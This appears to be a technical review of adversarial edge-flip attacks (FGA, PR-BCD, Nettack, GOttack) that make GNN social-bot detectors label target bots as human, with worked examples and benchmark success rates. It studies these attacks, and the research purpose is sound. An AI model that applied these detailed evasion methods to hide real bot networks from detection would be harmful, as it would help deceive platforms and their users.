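| add T–H3 | −0.574 | −0.236 | −0.651 | −0.282 |
| add T–H4 | −0.574 | −0.236 | −0.604 | −0.253 |
| add T–B2 | +0.315 | +0.222 | +0.328 | +0.225 |
| delete T–H1 | +0.282 | +0.722 | +0.267 | +0.614 |

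All the signs are right, but the ranking isn't. All three links to humans have larger estimates than the deletion of T–B1, the only flip that works. With GCN weights and a budget of one, FGA adds T–H3 and leaves T's score at 0.028, which is still a bot. (FGA's averaging of the two matrix entries halves every estimate and so doesn't affect the order.)

The main cause is that adding or deleting an edge changes the number of vectors being averaged. Suppose an account averages over $d$ vectors, including its own. The slope for a new neighbour is $1/d$, but the neighbour's share is only $1/(d+1)$ once the edge is fully added, so the estimate is $(d+1)/d$ times the true change. For a deletion, the estimate is $(d-1)/d$ of the true change. T averages over three vectors, so one layer makes additions look a third too strong and deletions a third too weak. A second layer adds to the error. At an account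 with 50 neighbours, the error per layer is about 2%.

The gradient also leaves out the target's effect on its new neighbour. Linking to T makes H3 look more bot-like, but this reaches T only through the new edge, whose weight is zero when the gradient is computed. So with plain averaging, H2, H3 and H4 tie, although H2 is the better choice.

For a bot with no edges, as most bots in Cresci-15 are, this second error can decide whether the attack succeeds. For example, suppose an isolated bot can link to one of two humans, one also isolated and the other linked to two further humans who have no other edges. With GCN weights, FGA estimates that the link to the isolated human would change the bot's score by −4.0 and the link to the connected one by −3.2. The bot's true score, which starts at 1, falls to exactly 0 with the isolated human and to −0.14 with the connected one. FGA therefore chooses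 the isolated human and fails, even though the other link would have worked.

The ReLU step can cause further errors. If a hidden unit outputs zero and a slight change to an edge would not activate it, the gradient through that unit is zero, even if adding or removing the whole edge would activate it.

*Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) includes a formal statement that gradient-based edge changes aren't guaranteed to improve the attacker's objective. FGA, which recomputes its gradient after each flip, still succeeds on the seven-account graph under plain averaging with a budget of two, regardless of how it breaks ties. An attacker could also run the surrogate on each of the 50 flips with the largest gradients and keep the best one, which would correct many ranking errors with little extra computation.

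### The memory needed for a full gradient

Software that stores a graph efficiently lists only the existing edges. It can compute gradients only for values it stores, so an absent edge has no gradient unless the program stores a zero for it. FGA's gradient matrix therefore has an entry for every pair of accounts, and doubling the number of accounts quadruples the memory the matrix needs.

At four bytes per entry, one such matrix takes 34 MB for BotSim-24 and 112 MB for Cresci-15, which any current graphics card can hold. For a million accounts, as in TwiBot-22, it takes $10^{12}\times4$ bytes, or 4 TB, not counting intermediate results.

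A direct attack needs only one row and the matching column of this matrix, because it can change only the target's own edges. For a million accounts, these take up about 8 MB. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) sets up the single-target problem this way, with one variable per account. An FGA implementation for the bot experiments could avoid the quadratic memory use, which comes from computing the full matrix.

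### PR-BCD: many small steps on a random block

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) introduced PR-BCD for large graphs, and mainly for global attacks, which spread one budget over all nodes. PR-BCD keeps the fractional edges of Xu and colleagues but works on a random block of $b$ possible edges at a time. Each edge in the block has a value $p$ between 0 and 1, which is both its fractional change and the probability of flipping it at the end.

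1. Draw $b$ possible edges at random and set every $p$ close to zero. For an attack on one target, draw only from the target's own edges.
2. Run the model on the graph with these fractional changes and compute the loss.
3. Take a gradient step: add the gradient, times a learning rate, to the values of $p$.
4. Project the values back onto the budget, as described below.
5. Replace the edges whose $p$ is zero with new random ones. If more than half of the block is above zero, replace the half with the lowest values instead.
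6. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing edges and continue on the final block with a falling learning rate. Keep the values from the round with the highest loss.
7. Turn these values into whole flips. The first candidate solution consists of the Δ edges with the largest $p$. For further candidates, flip each edge with probability $p$ and reject any draw that exceeds the budget. Return the candidate with the highest loss.

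The projection first clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the clipped values add up to more than Δ, it subtracts the same amount $\lambda$ from all of them before clipping:

$$\Pi(p)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(p-\lambda),\qquad\text{with }\lambda\text{ chosen so that}\ \sum\Pi(p)=\Delta$$

A simple search by repeated halving finds $\lambda$. Flips with small gradients drop to zero, and the rest compete for the budget.

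On the seven-account graph, PR-BCD corrects FGA's mistake. This example uses a budget of one, a block with all six flips, plain averaging, a learning rate of 1 and the negative of T's score as the loss. After the first gradient step, the three additions each have a value of 0.574 and the deletion of T–B1 has 0.315, for a total of 2.037. To meet the budget, the projection subtracts 0.259 from each, leaving each addition at 0.315 and the deletion at 0.056.

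PR-BCD computes the second gradient on a graph in which T already has a third of an edge to each of three humans. Adding more weight to those edges now helps less, and the deletion has the steepest slope. The deletion's value rises to 0.29 after three steps, 0.55 after five and 0.99 after eight, so PR-BCD returns it, which is the right flip.

The same run also shows a weakness of fractional edges. After the first step, T's score is already −0.069, because a third of an edge to a human pulls T toward "human" while barely affecting the human. Adding any single whole edge does not bring the score that low. A fractional solution can therefore succeed even if every rounded version of it fails, and Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the difference between fractional and rounded results.

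#### What the block saves, and what it leaves out

A program stores each edge in the block as two account numbers and a value. Geisler and colleagues count 8 bytes for each number and 4 for the value, so a block of 50,000 edges takes 1 MB, compared with 4 TB for the full matrix of a million accounts. Intermediate results add to both figures, and the model still needs its usual memory for the real edges.

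PR-BCD's drawback is that it examines only a small fraction of the possible edges in a large graph. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and 250 rounds with a block of 50,000 can examine at most 12.5 million of them, or 0.0025%. The attack can still work because many different flips are good enough. Geisler and colleagues found that on small graphs, PR-BCD did about as well as the full-matrix version across a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though extra rounds recovered some of the loss. For a graph of 169,000 nodes, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used a block of a million edges, with 200 rounds that replaced edges in the block and 50 that kept the block fixed.

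Covering the possible edges is much easier with a single target. On TwiBot-22, a block of 50,000 would hold about 5% of the target's possible edges at a time, so a few dozen rounds would reach most of them. On Cresci-15 and BotSim-24, which have fewer than 5,400 accounts each, the block could hold all of the target's possible edges. The random search then has almost no effect, and PR-BCD becomes nearly the same as the earlier attack by Xu and colleagues.

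### Cross-entropy and margin losses

With two classes, the cross-entropy of a target bot depends only on its margin $M$, computed here from the raw scores before softmax:

$$L_T=\ln(1+e^{-M}),\qquad \frac{\partial L_T}{\partial A_{ij}}=-(1-p_{\text{bot}})\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

The factor $1-p_{\text{bot}}$ is the surrogate's probability that the target is human. If the surrogate is 99.9% sure that the target is a bot, every entry of the loss gradient is a thousandth the size of the matching entry in the margin's gradient. The loss is then nearly flat, although the edges still affect the raw scores just as much.

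Using the margin itself as the loss removes this factor. The table gives the factor by which each loss multiplies the margin's gradient for a correctly classified bot.

| Loss | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 0.27 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| margin between probabilities | 0.39 | 0.013 | 0.000091 |
| tanh of the raw margin | 0.42 | 0.00018 | 0.000000008 |
| raw margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

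Not every margin loss helps. Xu and colleagues use the margin between probabilities, which flattens out just as cross-entropy does. For attacks on a single node, Geisler and colleagues avoid this by using the margin between raw scores.

The factor is the same for every edge at the target, so it changes the size of the gradients but not their order, and FGA uses only the order. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, $p_{\text{bot}}$ rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, which removes the part of the gradient that passes through the bot score. At a margin of roughly 100, the rest is too small to represent and also becomes zero, so FGA has no basis for choosing an edge.

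PR-BCD also depends on the size of the gradient, which determines how far $p$ moves in each step. With a confident surrogate and cross-entropy, the values in $p$ may stay close to zero for the whole run. PR-BCD still returns flips, because its first candidate consists of the flips with the Δ largest values, however small. But those values reflect little more than the gradient on the unchanged graph, so PR-BCD makes the same ranking errors as FGA.

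Some margin losses, such as the Carlini–Wagner loss, also stop at zero, so their gradient vanishes once the target is misclassified. In the seven-account run, this would stop PR-BCD after the first step, when the fractional graph already has T on the human side. The three additions would have the largest values, although none of them works alone, and a random draw would return just the deletion only about 2% of the time. Xu and colleagues include a setting that keeps the loss active until the target is misclassified by a chosen amount, which would reduce this problem.

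The tanh loss is the weakest in the table for confident targets because Geisler and colleagues designed it to concentrate on nodes near the decision boundary. This helps in a global attack, where cross-entropy uses much of the budget on nodes that are already misclassified and the Carlini–Wagner loss can use it on nodes that are too confident to flip. When an attack with a full gradient matrix changed 10% of the edges in Cora-ML, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83% to 66% with the tanh loss, 72% with cross-entropy and 75% with Carlini–Wagner. These results don't carry over to an attack on a single bot, because the attacker can't choose an easier target. Running PR-BCD on a single bot with the loss recommended for global attacks could give a much weaker attack than the method allows.

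### Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD side by side

| | Nettack | FGA | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it computes | the exact surrogate score after each possible flip | the gradient on the current graph | the gradient on a series of fractional graphs |
| Model it needs | a two-layer GCN without ReLU | a two-layer GCN | any GNN that is differentiable in its edges |
| How it chooses Δ flips | one at a time | one at a time | together |
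| Main assumption | the detector ranks flips as the linear surrogate does | a small change predicts the effect of a whole flip | a good fractional solution stays good after rounding |
| Work per target, $n$ accounts | about $\Delta n$ scores | Δ gradients | one gradient per round, for any Δ |
| Extra memory | the target's row of $\hat A^2$ | $n^2$ as published, $n$ for the target's edges only | the block size $b$ |
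| Edge direction | ignores it | averages the two directions | can treat each direction as a separate flip |

For 50 targets in TwiBot-22 with five flips each, FGA would need 250 gradients, PR-BCD would need 12,500 at 250 rounds per target, and Nettack would need 250 million scores. A gradient takes far more compute than one of Nettack's scores because it requires a pass over the graph, but FGA should still need the least compute of the three if it avoids the full matrix.

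PR-BCD can handle edge direction, which could matter on a follow graph. An attacker with access to BotRGCN could compute separate gradients for "T follows H2" and "H2 follows T" and see which edge works better. The bot experiments lose this advantage because they use a GCN surrogate.

That surrogate also makes it harder to apply the evidence for PR-BCD. On Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues found PR-BCD slightly stronger than Nettack on every model they tried, and attributed this to Nettack's linear surrogate. But they ran PR-BCD directly on the model under attack, so its advantage reflects both a better search and better access to that model.

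Another of their comparisons tested PR-BCD against SGA, a gradient attack that uses a linear GCN to choose flips within a small subgraph. With a budget of half the target's degree, PR-BCD fooled a linear GCN on 57% of Cora-ML targets and SGA fooled it on 43%. Against an ordinary GCN, the figures were 65% and 51%. PR-BCD led by 14 percentage points even when SGA used the same type of model as the one under attack, so at least part of PR-BCD's advantage probably comes from its search.

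The retest by Ngo and colleagues is closer to the bot experiments, since each attack there uses a fixed surrogate. With one flip per target and no retraining, these shares of targets fooled a GCN:

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| FGA | 27.9% | 25.5% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 28.1% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 34.5% |

The attacks rank as their methods would suggest. PR-BCD, which searches gradually, comes first, and FGA, which uses a single gradient, comes last. But the differences among the three attacks are small on a GCN with a budget of one. Ngo and colleagues report a spread of 0.04 to 0.07 for these results, presumably four to seven percentage points, and only PR-BCD's lead over FGA on CiteSeer clearly exceeds it.

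## GOttack: choosing accounts by their position in the graph

GOttack scores edge flips as Nettack does, but considers only accounts in one kind of position in the graph, roughly the end of a chain of links. Alom, Ngo and colleagues introduced it in *GOttack* (2025) as a poisoning attack, after noticing that existing attacks often chose such accounts. Limiting the candidates is meant to save time, and they argue that it also makes the attack stronger.

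### Graphlets and orbits

A graphlet is a small connected group of nodes and all the graph's edges between them. Graphlets with two to five nodes have 30 possible structures, 21 of which have five nodes.

An orbit is a position within a pattern. Two nodes share an orbit if the pattern's symmetry lets them swap places. In a line of three nodes, for example, the two ends share an orbit and the middle node has its own. The 30 patterns contain 73 orbits, numbered from 0 to 72.

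GOttack uses two of them:

- **Orbit 15** is either end of a line of five accounts. In A–B–C–D–E, it contains A and E.
- **Orbit 18** is the end of the long arm of a fork. If A links to B, B links to C, and C also links to D and E, then A is in orbit 18. D and E, the short arms, are in orbit 19.

An account usually belongs to many overlapping patterns, so it has a count for each orbit. GOttack assigns every account a category based on the two orbits with its largest counts, in either order. Category 1518 contains the accounts whose two largest counts are for orbits 15 and 18.

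The seven-account graph contains five connected groups of five accounts, three of them lines and two of them forks. They give these counts:

| Account | Orbit 15 | Orbit 18 | Other five-node orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 | 17 twice; 16, 19 and 20 once |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 16 twice |
| B2 | 2 | 0 | none |
| H1 | 0 | 0 | 16 and 21 twice; 17 once |
| H2 | 1 | 0 | 16, 19 and 20 once |
| H3 | 1 | 1 | none |
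| H4 | 1 | 0 | 19 twice |

Only H3 is in category 1518. The table leaves out patterns of two to four accounts. In a graph this small, those patterns are so common that the full rule would put no account in 1518. In a larger connected graph, patterns of five accounts usually far outnumber the smaller ones.

The category doesn't quite match the everyday sense of "peripheral". H4 has one link, like H3, but H4's link goes to H1, the best-connected account, so H4 mostly occurs as the short arm of a fork. B1 has two links and occurs in both orbits, but more often in orbit 16. An account with no links has a count of zero for every orbit, so it can't be in 1518.

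### How GOttack chooses a flip

1. Count the orbits of every account in the original graph, using a program called ORCA, and list the accounts in category 1518.
2. Train a two-layer GCN surrogate and remove its ReLU step, as in Nettack.
3. For each listed account, consider flipping its edge to the target.
4. Compute the target's margin on the surrogate after each of these flips, and make the flip that leaves the lowest margin.
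5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, keeping the original orbit counts.

Alom and colleagues describe the choice among candidates as gradient-based, but their formula is Nettack's exact surrogate score, with a similar shortcut for updating it. The main difference is that GOttack filters candidate flips by orbit, whereas Nettack filters them by their effect on the degree distribution.

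In the seven-account graph, the list contains only H3, so GOttack adds T–H3, which isn't enough to get T labelled human. The orbit filter excluded deleting T–B1, the only single flip that works, and adding T–H2, the best addition. A second flip wouldn't help, because the only one available would remove the edge GOttack just added.

With one flip and the same surrogate, the best candidate on a shorter list can't score higher than the best on the full list. So if GOttack beats Nettack with a budget of one, Nettack's degree test may have rejected a better flip, or the flip the surrogate ranked highest may have worked less well on the real model than a lower-ranked one. The difference may also be due to chance.

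#### Time saved and time spent

In Cora, 24% of nodes are in category 1518, so GOttack scores about a quarter as many flips as a full search would. But it has to count orbits first, and the time this takes grows with the number of accounts times the fourth power of the highest degree, which could be a serious problem on TwiBot-22. Counting took 0.17 seconds on Cora but 471 seconds on BlogCatalog, a dense network of 5,196 bloggers.

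GOttack took 512 seconds in total on BlogCatalog, so counting probably accounted for most of that time. Alom and colleagues say in their abstract that GOttack needs about 55% of the time of the fastest competing model. That figure matches only the comparison with Nettack on BlogCatalog, where Nettack was the slowest attack at 917 seconds. FGA (223 seconds), PR-BCD (259) and SGA (336) were all faster than GOttack on that dataset.

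### What "universal" means

GOttack's full title calls it a universal attack. Alom and colleagues use the word to mean that several attacks, across several datasets, tend to choose 1518 accounts. They also expect the resulting edits to work on different kinds of GNN.

GOttack is "universal" in a weaker sense than the attack in *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*. It searches for a new set of edits for each target and needs a surrogate trained on the graph in question. In *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker can compromise a trained GNN by flipping the links between any target and the same few "bad-actor" nodes.

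GOttack uses a pair of orbits fixed in advance, 15 and 18. It doesn't learn which orbits to use, although the paper's title refers to "graph orbits learning". If a graph has no accounts with that pair, GOttack falls back on fixed positions in smaller patterns, such as the end of a line of four accounts.

### The argument for linking to peripheral accounts

The case for category 1518 has four steps:

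- Neighbours tend to share a label, a property called homophily.
- Accounts in orbits 15 and 18 are at the edge of the graph, far from the target.
- Accounts far from the target therefore tend to have a different label.
- Linking the target to one of them brings in misleading information and changes the prediction.

Alom and colleagues support the claim about distance with a theorem on random walks, in which a walker repeatedly moves to a random neighbour. According to the theorem, a walker starting from any target takes longer on average to reach nodes in orbits 15 and 18 than to reach other nodes. This holds for T in the seven-account graph, where the walker takes an average of 25 steps to reach H3, more than for any other account.

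However, the theorem does not hold for every target. Starting from B2, the walker reaches B1, which occurs in both orbits, in one step, but needs nine steps on average to reach H1, which occurs in neither. An account in both orbits can still be right next to the target because an orbit describes the account's place in small patterns, not its distance from the target.

Even for T, remoteness is a poor predictor of the best flip. The second most remote account, B2, is 20 steps away and is a bot. Linking to H2, which is only 14 steps away, lowers T's score more than linking to H3 does.

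This follows from the GCN formula. Once the attacker adds an edge, the new neighbour's influence depends on its features, its degree and its own neighbours. If two accounts are the same in all these respects, linking the target to either has the same effect on a two-layer GCN, even if one was originally four steps away and the other forty. Distance can help the attacker only by indicating which accounts have a different label or different features.

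The paper's evidence on labels is also mixed. On Cora, when the attack went through category 1518 nodes, the target's two-step neighbourhood gained an average of 3.36 nodes with a different label from the target and 0.92 with the same label. Attacking through category 1922 nodes added more nodes with a different label, about 4.1, but was less effective. Alom and colleagues conclude that the change in label diversity isn't substantial.

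### Does the argument hold on a bot graph?

#### Neighbours and labels

Bots show weak homophily. *BotTrans*, a study of transferring bot detectors between networks, attributes the opposite pattern, heterophily, to bots that interact indiscriminately with humans to hide their activity. In the TwiBot-22 counts by Mukherjee and colleagues, 1,378 bots followed at least one human, more than twice as many as followed another bot. Chance would produce some of this difference, because 86% of the accounts are human.

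The usual measure of homophily, the share of edges that join two nodes with the same label, can be high even when bots link mostly to humans. Suppose that no bot in TwiBot-22 had a link to another bot. With the average degrees that Mukherjee and colleagues report, about 85% of edges would still join two humans. Alom and colleagues treat a graph as homophilous if this share is at least 50%, so this graph would qualify even though all of the bots' neighbours were human.

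This matters for the attack because a detector trained on such a graph, where many bots have human neighbours, may learn to treat a human neighbour as only weak evidence that an account is human.

#### Distance from the target

If the target has no links, no path connects it to any candidate, so distance can't be used to rank them. Most bots in Cresci-15 have no links. GOttack can still attack them, but the theorem isn't useful for these targets.

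BotSim-24's accounts are well connected, so most are probably within a few steps of each other and few are likely to be in category 1518. That category contains 20% to 24% of nodes in the three sparse citation networks in the GOttack paper, but 9% in PolBlogs and 3% in BlogCatalog, which are dense. If BotSim-24 resembles the dense networks, GOttack would have only around 90 to 270 candidates there.

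#### Bots at the edge of the graph

Bots have fewer links than humans in all three bot datasets, so many peripheral accounts may be bots. Linking to another bot usually makes a bot easier to detect. Alom and colleagues tested only citation and blog networks, so their results don't show how often an attacking bot would link to another bot. Anyone with the graph and its labels could check by counting the bots in category 1518.

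Cresci-15 may be an exception. Accounts without links can't be in group 1518, so the orbit filter removes most of the dataset's bots from the list. The filter could therefore help GOttack on this dataset for a reason unrelated to distance.

The surrogate also filters out bad candidates. If B2 were on the list with H3, GOttack would still choose H3, because linking to B2 raises T's score. The list therefore needs only one suitable human. On TwiBot-22, a list of 20% of all accounts would have 200,000 entries, at least 60,000 of them human, since the dataset has only about 140,000 bots. The claim that peripheral accounts have a different label could therefore be false for most of the list without weakening the attack much.

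#### The effect on the detector

Whether a new link misleads the detector depends on how the detector uses it. ORCA counts orbits in an undirected graph, so GOttack ignores who follows whom both when it makes the list and when it scores the flips. Nettack has the same weakness against BotRGCN.

The argument gives little reason to expect category 1518 to be especially useful on a bot graph. GOttack could still work well there, because it uses the surrogate to choose the final account, and a large list probably contains several good candidates.

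### Nettack's preference for the same accounts

The strongest evidence for category 1518 is that attacks with no knowledge of orbits often choose it. Alom and colleagues recorded which accounts Nettack used for its first and second flips:

| Dataset | Share of nodes in 1518 | Share of first flips | Share of second flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 51.6% | 61.3% |
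| PolBlogs | 9.4% | 97.5% | 60.0% |
| Pubmed | 20.1% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The preference isn't universal, even in the paper's own data. It is very strong in PolBlogs and clear in Cora and Citeseer. In Pubmed, it is slight for the first flip and reversed for the second, and in BlogCatalog it appears only in the second flip. FGA chose 1518 accounts for 60% of its first flips on Cora but only 20% on Citeseer, slightly less than their share of the nodes there.

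Having few links could explain much of it. Suppose T and each existing neighbour of the new account have a degree of four after the flip, counting the self-edge. If the new account had one neighbour before the flip, about two thirds of its influence on T comes from its own features. If it had 19, only an eighth does, and the rest comes from those neighbours. Averaging over many neighbours tends to give a moderate value, so the most extreme candidates, which Nettack looks for, will usually have few links. Accounts at the end of a chain often fit this description.

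An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to compare accounts in category 1518 with an equally large group of other accounts with few links. Alom and colleagues instead compare 1518 with other orbit categories and find it the most effective. Some of its advantage may come from its size, since a larger group gives the attack more accounts to choose from. On Citeseer, where categories 1518 and 1519 are almost equally large, 1518 did at most four percentage points better than 1519 against a GCN at any budget. Against GraphSAGE, another type of GNN, it did 6 to 36 points better, which neither group size nor the GCN weights can easily explain.

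### Results in the ICLR paper

Alom and colleagues ran the attacks on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed, PolBlogs and BlogCatalog, with budgets of one to five flips. They attacked a GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN. GraphSAGE handles a node's own vector separately from the average of its neighbours' vectors, and GIN adds up the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. In each of five random splits, they chose 40 targets the same way the Nettack paper did. Unlike the attacks in the bot experiments, these were poisoning attacks.

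The abstract claims that GOttack has the highest average misclassification rate over 155 tasks, each a combination of dataset, model and budget. The paper breaks down the results for 65 tasks on the three models above, which have no special defences. GOttack had the highest rate in 28, PR-BCD and SGA in 16 each, and Nettack in three. The paper reports an average of 58% for GOttack and 57% for both PR-BCD and SGA.

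Recalculating the averages from the results for each dataset gives GOttack a slightly larger lead:

| Model | GOttack | SGA | Nettack | PR-BCD | FGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 55% | 55% | 53% | 57% | 44% |
| GraphSAGE | 69% | 58% | 59% | 50% | 56% |
| GIN | 52% | 55% | 51% | 51% | 45% |
| All 65 tasks | 58% | 56% | 54% | 53% | 48% |

GOttack's lead comes entirely from GraphSAGE. PR-BCD beat it on a GCN, and SGA beat it on GIN. GOttack's best result was also on GraphSAGE, where its success rate on Citeseer rose from 61% with one edge flip to 97% with five. This could matter for bot detection, because BotRGCN, like GraphSAGE, keeps an account's own vector out of the neighbour average. But the GraphSAGE results involve retraining, so they may not carry over to evasion attacks.

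Some of the results for the competing attacks look too low. With one edge flip, PR-BCD fooled GraphSAGE on 8% of PolBlogs targets, while a random flip fooled it on 15%. An attack that does worse than random flips probably has unsuitable settings or a surrogate that poorly matches the model.

With a budget of one, GOttack had the highest rate in 7 of 15 tasks. Alom and colleagues report an "overall rate" of 52.08% for GOttack and 47.02% for Nettack, but these figures are medians. The means are 46.3% for SGA, 45.9% for GOttack and 44.8% for Nettack. Against four models designed to resist attacks, GOttack leads SGA on the median, 33.07% to 32.5%, but again trails it on the mean, 32.3% to 32.5%.

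With one flip, GOttack therefore beats Nettack by only about one percentage point on average. In the later retest by Ngo and colleagues, it did slightly worse than Nettack against a GCN on both Cora and CiteSeer.

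## Success rates when any edge at the target may be changed

Mukherjee and colleagues report success rates for attacks that may flip any one edge at the target. The four attacks get 93–99% of target bots labelled human on Cresci-15 and 72–84% on TwiBot-22. On BotSim-24, most results lie between 50% and 57%, and two GOttack results are much higher. GOttack has the highest average, but its lead depends almost entirely on those two results. Some of the published error margins are mathematically impossible.

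### What the success rate counts

For a set of target bots $V$, a detector $f$ and the original graph $G$, the success rate is

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\mathbb{1}\big[f(G,v)=\text{bot}\ \text{ and }\ f(G'_v,v)=\text{human}\big]$$

where $G'_v$ is the graph after the attack on $v$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The first condition holds for every target by design.

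The rate therefore ignores bots that the detector missed before the attack. If a detector catches half of all bots and an attack flips 80% of those, the success rate is 80%, but 90% of all bots end up labelled human if the operator attacks every bot that was caught. The detectors are weak on TwiBot-22, so a success rate there covers only the bots that were detected before the attack.

The success rate also depends heavily on which bots are attacked. In the seven-account graph with plain averaging and a budget of one, an edge flip can change the classification of only one bot, T. The best flips leave B1 at 0.333 and B2 at 0.278, which are both still positive, so the detector still classifies them as bots and the success rate over all three is 33%. The rate would be 100% if only the bot with the lowest margin were attacked, and 0% if only the bot with the highest margin were.

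With a budget of two, the attacker can also flip B2's label, even though B2 started with the highest margin. Cutting its only link and adding one to H2 lowers its score from 1 to −0.25. B1 started with a lower margin but has two neighbours, and no two edge changes bring its margin below 0.056. An account with few edges can be easy to flip however confident the detector was, because a small budget is enough to replace all its neighbours.

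### The benchmark on citation networks

Ngo and colleagues designed their benchmark partly to control for the choice of targets. Each run attacks 50 correctly classified nodes:

- the ten with the highest degree
- the ten with the lowest degree
- the ten with the highest margin
- the ten with the lowest margin
- ten at random.

The usual selection does not group targets by degree. Each rate below is an average over five data splits with three training runs per split, for a total of 750 attacks. The benchmark's headline count of 453,461 experiments is less informative, because only 98,960 of them evaluated attacks. The other 354,501 trained models to choose hyperparameters.

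The table gives success rates for evasion attacks that flip one edge. GNNGuard is a defence that removes edges between nodes whose features look dissimilar. PubMed is a citation network of 19,717 papers.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | CiteSeer, GCN | PubMed, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | CiteSeer, GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.2% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 25.5% | 35.6% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
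| Nettack | 29.6% | 28.1% | 33.7% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 34.5% | 29.6% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 25.6% | 35.9% | 8.4% | 4.7% |

With a single edge flip against a GCN, PR-BCD leads on Cora and CiteSeer but comes last of the four attacks on PubMed, where GOttack and FGA lead.

L1D-RND is a deliberately naive baseline that uses neither labels nor a surrogate. It picks at random whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it samples some nodes that aren't yet neighbours of the target and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To delete one, it samples some of the target's neighbours and cuts the edge to the one with the largest total of feature values, including those of that neighbour's own neighbours. On Cora and CiteSeer, its success rate is roughly half that of the real attacks, and against GNNGuard it does about as well as they do. L1D-RND had the highest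 success rate in 19 of 45 defended evasion settings. An attack's success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it chooses edges unless it is compared with such a baseline.

#### More flips

The average success rate across seven attacks and four undefended models on these three networks rose from 27.8% with one flip to 52.2% with five. Nettack gained most from the larger budgets. It had the best result in 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and budget (two to five flips).

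PR-BCD, whose surrogate is also a GCN, still beat Nettack against a GCN at every budget on Cora and CiteSeer, but it fell behind FGA against the other three models. On OGB-Arxiv, a network of 169,343 computer science papers, PR-BCD did worse than the naive baseline against GraphSAGE at every budget from two to five flips. At five flips, its success rate was 28%, compared with 35% for the baseline. PR-BCD may also do poorly in the bot experiments, where the surrogate is a GCN and the detectors aren't.

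#### Targets with many edges

Ngo and colleagues also break down success by the target's degree, averaging Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD over the four undefended models:

| Target's degree | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

These rates must include budgets of more than one flip, since a single flip rarely succeeds so often. Success falls unevenly as the target's degree rises (on Cora the rate is back up to 47% at degree 12), but the decline is far larger than any difference between the attacks. Using degree as a criterion for choosing targets lowered success by 9.8% on average, and by 26.3% for PR-BCD on PubMed with three flips against a GCN.

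On this evidence, Cresci-15 should be the easiest of the bot datasets to attack because its bots have the fewest edges, and BotSim-24 should be the hardest because its bots have the most.

#### Graphs where neighbours differ

The benchmark includes two networks of Wikipedia pages, Squirrel and Chameleon, in which linked pages often have different labels. With one edge flip against a GCN on Squirrel, PR-BCD succeeded on 70% of targets and FGA on 62%, but GOttack succeeded on only 13% and Nettack on 2%. Results were similar on Chameleon, where FGA succeeded on 62% of targets, PR-BCD on 58%, GOttack on 23% and Nettack on 3%.

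Nettack and GOttack both score edge flips on a surrogate model without the ReLU step, which might explain why they fail together. If bots that mostly link to humans make a follow graph resemble these networks, FGA and PR-BCD should outperform Nettack and GOttack there, but the bot results don't show this.

### How the bot experiments were set up

Mukherjee and colleagues drew 50 correctly classified bots at random. They describe this as the standard protocol of the Nettack and GOttack papers, but those papers chose half of their targets by margin. A random draw is a sensible way to represent the typical bot, but it also means most targets have few edges. In Cresci-15, at least 78% of bots have no edges, so about 39 of the 50 targets would be isolated.

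For graphs with at least 100,000 accounts (here only TwiBot-22), the attacks work only on the target's two-step neighbourhood, capped at 50,000 accounts. The two-layer GCN surrogate uses nothing further away, so this restriction loses no information about the existing edges.

If an attack can link the target only to accounts inside the subgraph, it has fewer new edges to choose from. Most of the million accounts are excluded, and a bot without edges has no candidates at all. In the seven-account graph, the restriction would rule out H3, the only account on GOttack's list, because it is three steps from T. On TwiBot-22, this setup therefore removes much of the distance that GOttack was supposed to exploit.

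The loss used for PR-BCD here may also not suit it. This loss is the margin between probabilities, which goes nearly flat once the surrogate is confident, although a very large step size of 1,000 may make up for that.

### Results with one flip

| Dataset and detector | Nettack | FGA | PR-BCD | GOttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15, GAT | 95.5 ± 3.2 | 94.8 ± 1.5 | 95.0 ± 1.4 | 95.0 ± 5.1 |
| Cresci-15, BotRGCN | 94.7 ± 6.6 | 96.9 ± 4.8 | 96.4 ± 8.4 | 98.5 ± 12.4 |
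| Cresci-15, S-HGN | 94.1 ± 2.5 | 92.5 ± 1.2 | 94.1 ± 1.2 | 94.1 ± 1.2 |
| TwiBot-22, GAT | 81.2 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.2 | 73.9 ± 1.5 | 82.1 ± 2.6 |
| TwiBot-22, BotRGCN | 79.8 ± 6.8 | 71.9 ± 4.2 | 75.8 ± 6.1 | 84.3 ± 11.6 |
| TwiBot-22, S-HGN | 83.5 ± 1.2 | 75.9 ± 2.5 | 78.1 ± 2.0 | 80.9 ± 2.3 |
| BotSim-24, GAT | 53.8 ± 4.1 | 52.1 ± 1.6 | 51.3 ± 4.1 | 91.5 ± 1.5 |
| BotSim-24, BotRGCN | 56.6 ± 6.6 | 55.7 ± 7.0 | 50.6 ± 8.0 | 57.2 ± 2.3 |
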